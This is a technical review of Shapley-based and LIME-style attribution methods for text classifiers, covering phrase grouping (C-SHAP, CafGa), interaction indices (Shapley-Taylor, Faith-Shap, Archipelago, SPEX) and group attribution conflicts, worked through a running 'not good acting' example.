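The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls as the text loses more units. The table shows, for a text of five phrases, how much of its total weight each method gives to texts with a given number of phrases missing. It leaves out the empty text, which has almost no weight in LIME and which KernelSHAP matches exactly.

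| Phrases missing | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% |

LIME gives most weight to texts similar to the original, so its score for a phrase tends to be closer to the removal score than to the phrase-alone score. Its scores also don't necessarily add up to the model's output.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of a word's score. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score with a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. Researchers have since proposed many variants of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) classifies them by the part of the method they change and the problem they address.

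### Nested groups in the partition explainer

Many published explanations of text classifiers already use groups because SHAP, the software package that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods, does so by default. Fulop (2024) notes in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the package's default for text is the partition explainer, which divides the text into a tree of nested groups, down to single tokens. Fulop points out that the resulting scores, labelled Owen values in SHAP's documentation, are strictly speaking Winter values, which extend Owen values to several levels of groups.

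*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for a tree that splits in two at every step. To score a word, the method follows the branches down to it. At each split, it gives half the weight to contexts that include the other branch and half to contexts that leave it out. If the tree first separates "not good" from "acting" and then "not" from "good", the scores are again −3.25, 0.25 and −1.

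According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the number of evaluations on a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 16 tokens, that is hundreds of evaluations, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values.

In practice, the user limits the number of evaluations. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the method keeps splitting the group with the highest total score until it reaches the limit, and the members of any unsplit group share its score equally. If it stopped before splitting "not good", both words would get −1.5, making "good" look as negative as "not". Neighbouring words may therefore have identical scores because of the limit rather than the classifier's behaviour.

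SHAP also includes a coalition explainer that accepts a user-defined hierarchy. In SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, a flat hierarchy, with no groups, reproduces the ordinary Shapley values.

### C-SHAP and CafGa

In two systems from 2025, people choose the groups of words. Menzio, Fersini and Paris (2025) designed theirs, *C-SHAP*, for financial terms such as "interest rate", whose meaning doesn't follow simply from the separate words. They took terms from a financial glossary and added plurals, giving 492 collocations, or fixed word combinations. The classifier was FinBERT, a BERT-based model for financial sentiment. It labelled sentences from Federal Reserve minutes and speeches as positive, negative or neutral. Every sentence mentioned the dollar and contained at least one of the collocations.

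Menzio and colleagues compared standard SHAP with two versions of C-SHAP. The first version, P, always masks the words of a collocation together. The second, P+C, also changes the tree of nested groups so that these words merge before any others. The table shows some of the scores for a sentence about the dollar's strength, which FinBERT classified as positive with a probability of 83%.

| Word | SHAP | C-SHAP (P) | C-SHAP (P+C) |
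|---|---|---|---|
| widening | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| interest | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| rate | −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| differentials | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.018 |

The scores of the two words in "interest rate" add up to 0.018 with SHAP, 0.026 with P and 0.024 with P+C. The larger changes in P+C are outside the collocation, where "differentials" loses almost three-quarters of its score. Here too, regrouping some words changes the scores of others.

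*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups. The interactive tool starts with words, sentences or paragraphs as units, and the user can then make any phrase a separate unit. KernelSHAP scores the units. The models are from OpenAI and write an answer instead of returning class probabilities, so CafGa requests ten answers for each altered text and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". The resulting probability estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%.

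### Evidence on agreement with people

For C-SHAP, three financial experts compared P+C with standard SHAP on 75 sentences containing "interest rate" or "interest rates". The two explanations were equivalent for 16 sentences. For the other 59, most of the experts preferred P+C in 54 cases, including 49 where all three did, and SHAP in five.

The comparison favoured C-SHAP from the start, because the experts also had to check whether "interest" and "rate" had scores of the same sign and size. P+C is built to keep the two words together, and in the example it gave them identical scores. The results are good evidence that experts like consistent scores for a financial term they know, but the comparison covered only one term and its plural.

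Ten people used CafGa to create explanations for five kinds of task, including classifying restaurant reviews and answering questions that required several facts. Four other people with a background in machine learning then chose the most helpful of three explanations for each of a series of predictions. On average across the tasks, they chose the CafGa explanation 64% of the time. They chose MExGen, which scores large units first and then subdivides the most important one, 28% of the time, and SHAP's partition explainer 8% of the time.

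CafGa did best on the questions that required several facts, with 75%. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people can separate the facts into sensible phrases, while the automatic methods produce unnatural ones. The study was small, as they acknowledge. Participants also judged how well an explanation informed them about the model's reasoning without any independent record of that reasoning, so they could have preferred an explanation with neat phrases even if its scores were wrong.

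### Evidence on faithfulness

Menzio and colleagues don't report removing the top-scored words or phrases to measure the effect on FinBERT. They show that SHAP and C-SHAP agree on the words with the highest average scores, such as "strengthened" for positive sentences and "pessimistic" for negative ones. This agreement suggests that grouping left the main results intact, but it isn't evidence that the new scores for "interest rate" are more accurate.

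The negative score for "rate", which they call counterintuitive, may be correct. FinBERT might respond differently to "rate" when "interest" is missing, much as the classifier in the example does to "good" when "not" is missing. Masking the two words together can't test this, because "rate" then never appears without "interest".

CafGa includes a faithfulness test. It removes the top-scored units one by one and measures how far the output moves from the original, then does the reverse, adding units to an empty text. In the published example, GPT-4o-mini correctly decided not to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who disliked raw meat. The explanation's fidelity score was 0.77 with whole sentences as units, and rose to 0.96 when the user separated phrases such as "only dish".

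The smaller units probably account for some of the increase. CafGa measures progress by the share of words removed, so that large groups don't have an unfair advantage. A short phrase that contains the decisive fact then does better than the whole sentence around it, even though both identify the same fact. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because both the scores and the check on them come from removing words. They don't report fidelity scores for CafGa, MExGen and the partition explainer side by side, so the 64% preference for CafGa has no matching result on faithfulness.

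## Interaction between words is not the importance of the phrase

The four scores for "not good" measure how much the phrase matters, but not how much of its effect comes from the two words being together. By itself, "not" moves the log-odds by −1 and "good" moves them by 2, so "not good" would have a value of 1 if their effects added. Its actual value is −2, and the difference of −3 is the interaction between the two words. An interaction can be large even if the phrase barely affects the output, and it can be zero even if the phrase determines the prediction.

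### The Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, extends this subtraction to groups of any size. It is the value of a set of words minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. (The empty text has a value of 0 here, so it drops out.)

| Words | v(S) | Dividends of smaller subsets | Dividend I(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
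| acting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not good | −2 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −3 |
| not acting | −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| good acting | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| not good acting | −4 | −1 + 2 + 0 − 3 + 0 + 1 = −1 | −3 |

The last row means that the full text scores 3 lower than the single words and pairs would predict.

A single formula, which works by inclusion and exclusion, gives the same numbers:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

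The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For "not good", the sum is v(not good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(empty) = −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3.

The conversion loses no information, because adding up the dividends of all the subsets of S gives back v(S). The list of dividends is also called the Möbius transform of v, as in *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022).

Dividends also give a simpler way to calculate Shapley values. When words arrive in a random order, a dividend appears at the moment its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. A word's Shapley value is therefore its equal share of every dividend it belongs to:

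- "not": −1 − 3/2 + 0/2 − 3/3 = −3.5
- "good": 2 − 3/2 + 1/2 − 3/3 = 0
- "acting": 0 + 0/2 + 1/2 − 3/3 = −0.5

The score for "good" is zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The positive ones are 2 from the word by itself and 0.5 from its pairing with "acting", and the negative ones are −1.5 from its pairing with "not" and −1 from the three-word dividend.

### The Shapley interaction index

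The dividend of −3 describes "not good" with no other words around it. When "acting" is present, the same subtraction gives a stronger interaction:

v(not good acting) − v(not acting) − v(good acting) + v(acting) = −4 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −6

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction over all contexts, just as the Shapley value averages a single word's contribution. For a group S in a text of n words, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give it as:

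index(S) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × (interaction of S when T is present)

Here T runs over every set of words outside S. For "not good", T is either empty or "acting", and each has a weight of 1/2. The index is therefore (−3 − 6)/2 = −4.5.

For a pair, the index also measures how much one word's Shapley value depends on the other word. The Shapley value of "not" is −5.5 if "good" is always present and −1 if it is always absent, so the difference is again −4.5.

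### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

The index is poorly suited to dividing up the output. The Shapley values of the words already add up to −4, the full change in the output, so any scores for pairs are added to that total. The index also counts larger interactions more than once. The three-word dividend of −3 adds −1.5 to each of the three pairs, or −4.5 in total.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give a starker example, a majority vote in which the output is 1 if at least two of three words are present and 0 otherwise. Any one word alone leaves the output at 0, yet the index is zero for every pair.

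Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, makes the scores for words and pairs add up to the change in the output. The user first sets the largest group size to score. For pairs, the index then works as follows:

- Each single word gets its value alone, so "good" scores 2.
- Each pair gets its average interaction in the context of the words that arrive before both of its members in a random order. "Acting" arrives before both "not" and "good" in a third of all orders, so "not good" scores (2/3)(−3) + (1/3)(−6) = −4.

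*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, presents Shapley-Taylor as its main extension of Shapley values to joint effects.

Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor index scores a single word only by its effect when added to the empty text. Because efficiency fixes the sum of all the scores, the pair scores must then account for whatever the single-word scores leave out. They propose Faith-Shap, which extends the regression behind KernelSHAP with a term for every pair, or for larger groups if the user wants them. It finds the scores that best predict v for all subsets, using KernelSHAP's weights. The table compares the three indices for "not good acting".

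| Words | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −3.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| good | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| acting | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not good | −4.5 | −4 | −4.5 |
| not acting | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| good acting | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −10.5 | −4 | −4 |

For all six partial texts, the Faith-Shap scores add up to within 0.5 of the text's value. The Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the exact value for single words but are off by 1 for every pair.

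The choice of index can change the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues describe a game with 11 workers who produce nothing unless at least two take part. Each participant then adds 1 to the output, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the true loss. Shapley-Taylor gives 0.1, which makes the workers look cooperative, and the Shapley interaction index gives 0.

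The usual axioms of linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition allow only one score per word, but several pair scores satisfy all four. Dhamdhere and colleagues get a unique pair score by adding an axiom about how larger interactions are passed down to pairs, and Tsai and colleagues get one by requiring the best fit. Faith-Shap is better for predicting what the classifier does with parts of a text, but its individual scores are harder to interpret. Its 2.5 for "good" is a regression coefficient, while Shapley-Taylor's 2 is the classifier's response to the word alone.

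Faith-Shap is also easier to estimate. For 15-word film reviews classified by BERT, estimating it to a set accuracy took 887 evaluations, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

### Phrases that separate interaction from importance

The phrases in this table have invented log-odds for "positive". They show that importance and interaction can vary independently.

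| Phrase | First word alone | Second word alone | Both words | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping, beautiful | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| superb, excellent | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| not bad | −1 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| blown away | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"Gripping, beautiful" is the most important phrase but has no interaction, because the effects of its two adjectives add up. In "superb, excellent", either word alone has the full effect of the phrase, so the interaction is negative even though both words are praise. "Not bad" does not change the output, yet its interaction is as strong as any in the table.

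The sign is reversed for redundant criticism. If "dull" and "boring" each move the log-odds to −4, and the two together also move them to −4, their interaction is −4 + 4 + 4 = 4. A reader who takes that for the phrase's score would wrongly conclude that the two words together make the classifier's prediction more positive.

Idioms are at the other extreme. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs", which stops meaning heavy rain if any of its four words is missing. Suppose that a classifier looks for severe weather, "raining" alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the whole idiom adds 4, and the other words have no effect unless all four are present. The four-word dividend is then 3.5, nearly the whole value of the phrase. The Shapley value divides this dividend equally among the four words,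 so "cats" scores 0.875, which wrongly suggests that the classifier treats the word by itself as a sign of severe weather.

Tsai and colleagues found comparable cases in a BERT classifier of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" both had negative scores, but their interaction was 0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" both had positive scores, but their interaction was −0.375. "Appalling waste", also in a negative review, had a positive interaction of 0.357, which suggests that the two words are redundant. This could be partly because Tsai and colleagues measured probability. On that scale, two words can look redundant even if their effects on the log-odds add up.

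Some interactions have no counterpart in grammar. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a convolutional network, an older type, and found a strong interaction between "A" and "crisp" in a review that opens "A crisp psychological drama". "A" had almost no effect by itself. They suggest that the network used "A" to detect that "crisp" came at the start of the review, where the word counted for more.

### Archipelago

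*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method based on the difference between the strength of an interaction and the importance of a phrase. In one of the paper's examples, a negative review contains the words "bad" and "awful". Shapley-Taylor gives the pair a positive score because the words are redundant, even though the pair counts against the film. Archipelago therefore uses interactions only to find groups of words, and scores the groups in a separate step.

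To find groups, it measures each pair's interaction twice, once with all the other words present and once with all of them absent, and averages the squares of the two results. For "not good" this gives (36 + 9)/2 = 22.5, compared with 4.5 for "not acting" and 2.5 for "good acting". It then merges pairs that share a word into larger groups. A text of 20 words needs only 422 model evaluations, because many pairs reuse the same ones.

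A group's score is the value of the group alone minus the value of the empty text, which is the phrase-alone score from the previous section. "Not good" gets −2, the sum of the dividends −1, 2 and −3. The score therefore includes both the interaction and the effects of the separate words.

Tsang and colleagues prove that these scores add up to the change in the output if the groups don't interact, but in the example they do interact. Keeping only the strongest pair gives −2 for "not good" and 0 for "acting", which misses half of the change of −4. Merging every interacting pair puts the whole text in one group, and its score of −4 doesn't show how different parts of the text contribute to the change.

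In their experiments, Archipelago agreed with human annotators' labels better than the other methods did, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. Researchers still use it for comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers.

### AND and OR interactions

A Harsanyi dividend describes an AND relationship, since the effect appears only when every word in the set is present. Redundant words are easier to describe with OR. Chen, Lou and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to produce the negative effect. They define the OR interaction of a set S in a text N as:

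I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(N without T)

The sum again runs over every subset T of S. This is the dividend formula with presence and absence exchanged, so it removes words from the full text instead of adding them to the empty one. An AND term counts towards the output when all its words are present, and an OR term counts when at least one is.

Either AND terms or OR terms can express any function of which words are present, because "x or y" equals x + y − (x and y) when each is 0 or 1. For the earlier review "dull, boring, tedious", where any one word is enough, a single OR term of −4 is a complete description. The same description takes seven AND terms: −4 for each word, 4 for each pair and −4 for all three.

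For "not good acting", AND terms give a shorter description. The table shows both versions, and each reproduces all eight values of v exactly.

| Words | AND terms only | OR terms only |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −7 |
| good | 2 | −3 |
| acting | 0 | −2 |
| not good | −3 | 6 |
| not acting | 0 | 3 |
| good acting | 1 | 2 |
| not good acting | −3 | −3 |

The OR terms for single words are the leave-one-out scores. The OR term for "not good" is 6, which is the interaction when "acting" is present, −6, with the sign reversed. Both columns are for the same classifier, so a statement that "not good" has a negative interaction is incomplete without the kind of term.

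Chen, Lou and colleagues split the output into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms, and search for the split that makes the total size of the terms as small as possible. By this rule, the AND-only version above is better than the OR-only version, because its terms have a total size of 10 rather than 26. A short description is convenient, but it isn't necessarily how the network works. Chen, Lou and colleagues also found that two searches on the same BERT classifier could end with only 21% of their top interactions in common.

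### How SPEX finds interactions in long texts

All of these definitions are hard to apply to long texts. A 300-word review contains about 20 billion groups of up to five words, so no method can check them one at a time. SPEX, a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2025, relies on most interactions being close to zero, a property called sparsity, and on the large ones involving only a few words each.

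Chen, Lou and colleagues cite a proof that, under some common conditions, a well-trained network has only a small number of sizeable AND interactions. SPEX doesn't search for AND interactions directly, however, because small errors in the outputs can grow large in the alternating sums. It uses Fourier coefficients, which don't amplify errors in this way:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) × F(T)

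Each set of words T has a coefficient F(T), which is added when an even number of the words in T are present and subtracted when the number is odd. For "not good", the coefficient is −1.125. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its interaction averaged equally over all contexts, which is −4.5 for "not good".

The search has four steps:

1. SPEX creates three families of masked texts, usually with 256 patterns each. Within a family, random rules determine which words are masked together. Combining the outputs gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of the coefficients for a great many sets of words. If few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain exactly one large coefficient.
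2. It runs each family again with the masking reversed for a chosen selection of words. This flips the sign of a coefficient if the selection includes an odd number of its words. After several selections, the pattern of flips identifies the set of words. The selections come from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so SPEX can identify the set even if some of the signs are wrong.
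3. It subtracts each identified coefficient from the other totals that contain it. This often leaves another total with only one large coefficient, and the process repeats until SPEX finds no more.
4. The coefficients it has found make up a short formula that predicts the output for any set of words. Simple conversions turn them into dividends, Shapley values or any of the indices above.

With the usual settings, SPEX needs 35,328 model calls for a 300-word review, which takes about three minutes at 5 milliseconds per call. The number of calls rises slowly with length, to 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. For texts of up to 14 words, evaluating every subset takes fewer calls than SPEX.

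### Measured fidelity

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT classifier with 160 film reviews, using the logit for "positive" as the output. They masked 10,000 random sets of words per review and used R² to measure how well each explanation predicted the resulting output. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output.

| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf values | Shapley values (KernelSHAP) |
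|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The negative figures for Shapley values are weak evidence about their quality, because this test removes about half of the words from a typical text, while KernelSHAP gives most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. LIME and Banzhaf values are a fairer comparison for SPEX, which beats both at every length.

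Most of the improvement seems to come from pairs. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, a method that scores every word and every pair reached 0.90, close to SPEX's 0.93. SPEX's advantage is that it still works on longer texts, where scoring every pair was impractical in these experiments.

A high R² shows only that the formula predicts the classifier's response to texts with half their words replaced by an unknown-word token. Such texts are unlike anything a reviewer would write, and the formula could fit them well but still be wrong about the complete review or small changes to it.

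### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. Under this assumption, if a set of three words has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it are likely to have large coefficients too.

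To check this, they took the largest coefficients for 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. For each coefficient, they removed one word at a time from its set and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. The average rate was consistently above 80%. But the coefficients came from SPEX, so the check can't detect interactions that SPEX misses.

ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. A tree might split first on whether "not" is present and then, in each branch, on whether "good" is, so "good" can have a different effect in each case. ProxySPEX can then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without calling the model again. It keeps the largest coefficients, of which about 200 are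 enough, and may adjust their sizes in a final regression.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for the same fidelity. In their experiments, a 256-word review took between 4,096 and 16,384 calls, depending on the setting. Across four datasets, including two for question answering and one of images, ProxySPEX's fidelity was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model with one score per word. Because ProxySPEX also has to train trees, its running time falls by less than its number of calls. With DistilBERT, it was about three times as fast as SPEX.

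### When the sparsity assumption could fail

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if interactions are not sparse, and their results suggest that sparsity is a matter of degree. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept an average of 370 coefficients, or 37% of those possible. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it kept only 82, and its R² fell to 0.71. The classifier may have used many small interactions that SPEX couldn't separate from noise. When a Llama model wrote answers to questions that required counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, R² was between 0.48 and 0.67.

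ProxySPEX probably also struggles with long fixed expressions. Suppose that a classifier responds to a ten-word legal disclaimer only when every word is present. This effect is one large dividend with no others, but in Fourier terms it is spread over 1,024 coefficients, each 1/1,024 of its size. Random masking also leaves the disclaimer intact in only about one text in 1,024, so ProxySPEX's trees would have almost no examples to learn from. A four-word idiom is much easier to find, because one masked text in 16 contains all of it.

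ProxySPEX is also weak when a large interaction has no large subsets. Butler and colleagues simulated this with ten random groups of five words, and the trees did poorly. A text classifier would pose the same problem if its output depended only on whether the number of negations was odd or even. Over random maskings, no single negation would change the average output, so a tree would gain nothing by splitting on any one of them. SPEX could still find the pattern if it involved only a few words, because it would appear as one large coefficient.

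## Why a phrase's score differs from the sum of its words' scores

When "not good" is treated as one player, it scores −3, but the Shapley values of its two words add up to −3.5. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) call this kind of difference an attribution conflict and trace it to interactions that contain some but not all of a phrase's words. Their proof is correct, but it applies to a new group score that they define, and the difference between −3 and −3.5 has another cause.

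### The argument

Zheng and colleagues measure the output in log-odds, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sum of AND and OR interactions reproduces the classifier's output exactly for every masked version of a text.
2. A word's Shapley value is its equal share of every interaction it belongs to.
3. A group should receive its members' shares, but only from interactions that contain the whole group, because only those treat the group as a unit.
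4. The members' own Shapley values also include shares of partial interactions, which contain some of the group's words but not all of them. These shares are the whole difference between the group's score and the sum.
5. If the classifier has no partial interactions for a group, the difference disappears. The strength of the partial interactions therefore shows how far the classifier is from treating the group as a unit.

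The score for a group S is:

score(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) × I(T)

The sum runs over every set T that contains all of S. For "not good", these sets are the phrase itself and the full text, each with a dividend of −3. The phrase's own dividend counts in full. Two-thirds of the full text's dividend counts, because the phrase has two of the three words. The score is −3 − 2 = −5.

The partial interactions make up the rest. "Not" alone contributes −1, "good" alone contributes 2, "not acting" contributes 0, and "good" gets half of the 1 from "good acting". These add up to 1.5, and adding that to −5 gives −3.5, the sum of the two Shapley values.

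Zheng and colleagues don't try to eliminate the conflict. They argue that there is no universally accepted way to divide an input into units, and that a score is more faithful when it accounts for the difference than when it hides it.

Most of the argument is algebra and holds for any classifier, but the rule that a group gets credit only from interactions containing all of its words is a choice. Under this rule, a word's individual effect counts as a partial interaction, so it doesn't contribute to the phrase's score. The earlier phrase "gripping, beautiful" therefore scores 0, although each of its words scores 3 as a group of one.

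The score also depends on the choice between AND and OR terms. Under the previous section's OR-only description of the same classifier, "not good" scores 4 instead of −5, while the Shapley values don't change.

### Why the one-player score differs from the sum

Zheng and colleagues define the conflict as a difference between two scores for the same phrase. One is the sum of its words' Shapley values when every word in the text is a player, and the other is the phrase's Shapley value when the whole phrase is a single player. The new score in their proof is neither of these.

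To see where those two scores differ, take an interaction that involves t words from the phrase and o words from outside it. If all the words are separate players, they share the interaction equally, and the phrase's words together get t/(t + o). If the phrase is one player, there are only o + 1 players to share it, and the phrase gets 1/(o + 1). The difference is:

1/(o + 1) − t/(t + o) = −o(t − 1) / [(o + 1)(t + o)]

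This is zero if o = 0 or t = 1. The two scores can therefore differ only because of interactions that contain at least two words from the phrase and at least one from outside it. The result also holds for OR interactions, because the Shapley value divides those equally too.

The table shows the share of each dividend that "not good" receives under the three scores. It leaves out the dividend of "acting" by itself, which contributes to none of them.

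| Interaction | Dividend | Summed | One player | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| not acting | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| good acting | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| not good acting | −3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Score for "not good" | | −3.5 | −3 | −5 |

The summed and one-player columns differ only in the row for the full text, where they count two-thirds and half of the interaction, a difference of 0.5. This interaction contains the whole phrase, so it isn't a partial interaction.

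This conflict remains even without the partial interactions. Suppose a classifier has only two interactions, −3 for "not good" and −3 for the full text. "Not" and "good" then have Shapley values of −2.5 each. Their sum, −5, equals the new score, consistent with the proof. But the phrase contributes −3 when added first and −6 when added after "acting", so its one-player score is the average, −4.5.

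An example from Zheng and colleagues has the same problem. In it, a model splits "raining" into two tokens, "rain" and "-ing", and has an interaction among the five tokens of "raining cats and dogs". Suppose that this is the only interaction and that it adds 4 to the output. Each token gets 0.8, so the two tokens of "raining" get 1.6 together. With whole words as players, "raining" is one of four and gets 1. The two scores for "raining" differ even though the model never uses "rain" without "-ing".

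### What game theorists knew about merging

Game theorists had already studied this difference by asking whether players gain from joining forces. In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) consider a vote that passes only if all n voters agree. A group of c voters is worth 1/(n − c + 1) as a unit, but its members' separate values add up to c/n. If three of five voters form a bloc, their share falls from 3/5 to 1/3, because the bloc has one veto, the same as each of the other two voters.

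Merging can also raise a phrase's score. Flores and colleagues cite a result by Ilya Segal that a pair's gain from merging depends on how outsiders change the interaction between its members, rather than on whether the members work well together. In "not good acting", the word "acting" strengthens the interaction between "not" and "good" from −3 to −6. Merging "not" and "good" gives the phrase a smaller share of that extra −3, which raises its score from −3.5 to −3. If the interaction had been −3 with or without "acting", merging would have made no difference.

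If a classifier has only single-word and pair effects, a phrase gets the same score whether its words' scores are summed or the phrase is treated as one player. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, describe one such case, where a group's value is the total weight of the links between its members. Jullum and colleagues' condition for agreement, that each phrase contributes separately, is therefore stricter than necessary. A pair effect between "good" and "acting", for example, doesn't make the two scores for "not good" differ, even though "acting" is outside the phrase.

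Grouping the rest of the text creates further differences. If "good" interacts with two words in another phrase, it gets a third of the effect when every word is a player. When each phrase is a single player, the phrase containing "good" gets half. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives a similar result for groups of variables that affect a model's accuracy. Interactions within a group and two-way interactions between groups don't affect the difference between the group's score and the sum of its variables' scores, but some larger interactions across groups do. The paper proposes using this difference to measure those larger interactions. A large difference is good evidence that they exist, but a small one is weak evidence that they don't, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

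### Inert words

Zheng and colleagues extend the null-player axiom to groups. Under their version, which they call the dummy axiom, a phrase scores zero if it contains at least one word that never changes the output. In a 2023 draft, they stated the axiom only for groups in which no word ever changes the output.

The stronger version follows from their formula. Adding an inert word never changes the output, so every interaction that contains the word is zero. A phrase's score uses only interactions that contain the whole phrase, so a phrase that includes an inert word scores zero.

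Suppose "worst" lowers the log-odds by 5 and "the" never has any effect. Then "the worst" scores 0, while the removal, phrase-alone, one-player and summed scores are all −5. "Waste of good", from the film review in the first section, would also score 0 if "of" never had any effect, however strongly "waste" and "good" interacted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the group may have a non-zero score once the word with no effect is left out.

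Few words have exactly zero effect in a real network, but a very small effect causes the same problem. If "the" never moves the log-odds by more than 0.01, then in a text consisting only of "the worst", the phrase's score must be within 0.02 of zero. Adding an article to a selected phrase could therefore erase nearly all of its score.

By contrast, Flores and colleagues require that adding an inert player to a group leave the group's value unchanged. Kępczyński and Skibski require the same of scores that measure a group's total worth. They distinguish these from synergy scores, which measure what a group gains from its members being together. If every player contributes a fixed amount, a group's total-worth score should equal the sum of its members' contributions, and its synergy score should be zero.

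By this test, the new score measures synergy, since "gripping, beautiful" gets 0. The dummy axiom is reasonable for a synergy score, because "the" and "worst" have no joint effect. But Zheng and colleagues present the score as a measure of a group's importance and contrast it with interaction indices. A reader who interprets it as importance would conclude that "the worst" hardly matters to the prediction.

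### Telling a phrase from two fragments

Measuring synergy can help separate real phrases from unrelated pairs of words. In an example by Kępczyński and Skibski, players A and B produce one unit together, and C and D produce another. Similarly, suppose a review contains "blown away" and "top notch", and each phrase adds 1 to the log-odds only when both its words are present. A good phrase score should separate "blown away" from the meaningless pair "blown" and "top".

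| Score | "blown" and "away" | "blown" and "top" |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1 | 1 |
| One player | 1 | 1 |
| Union Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 | 0 |

The summed and one-player scores don't distinguish the two pairs. The score from Zheng and colleagues separates them completely, because no interaction contains both "blown" and "top".

Kępczyński and Skibski propose the Union Shapley value, which removes a group's words one at a time and adds up their Shapley values, each calculated in the text that remains just before the word is removed. For the group "not good" in "not good acting", "not" has a Shapley value of −3.5. Removing it leaves "good acting", where "good" has a value of 2.5, so the total is −1. Removing "good" first gives 0 for "good" and then −1 for "not", which is the same total. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that the order never affects the total.

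This value counts each interaction once, no matter how many of its words are in the group. It therefore favours the pair "blown" and "top", since deleting those two words breaks both phrases. The value could help an editor weaken a prediction with as few deletions as possible, but it is a poor guide to which words belong together.

For a pair of words, the summed score minus the Union Shapley value is what Kępczyński and Skibski call the Intersection Shapley value, a measure of synergy. For "not good" it is −3.5 − (−1) = −2.5. The score from Zheng and colleagues is exactly twice the Intersection Shapley value for every pair.

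### Three measures of whether a phrase is a unit

Zheng and colleagues also propose three measures of whether the model treats a group of words as a unit. They call a group that passes a "faithful coalition". Here, "faithful" describes how the model treats the words, not whether a particular explanation is accurate.

All three measures compare interactions that contain the whole group with partial ones, and run from 0 to 1:

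- R(i) splits word i's Shapley value into a part from whole-group interactions and a part from partial ones. It is the absolute size of the whole-group part divided by the sum of the two absolute sizes.
- R′(i) is similar, but it takes the absolute size of every interaction before adding them up, so positive and negative effects can't cancel.
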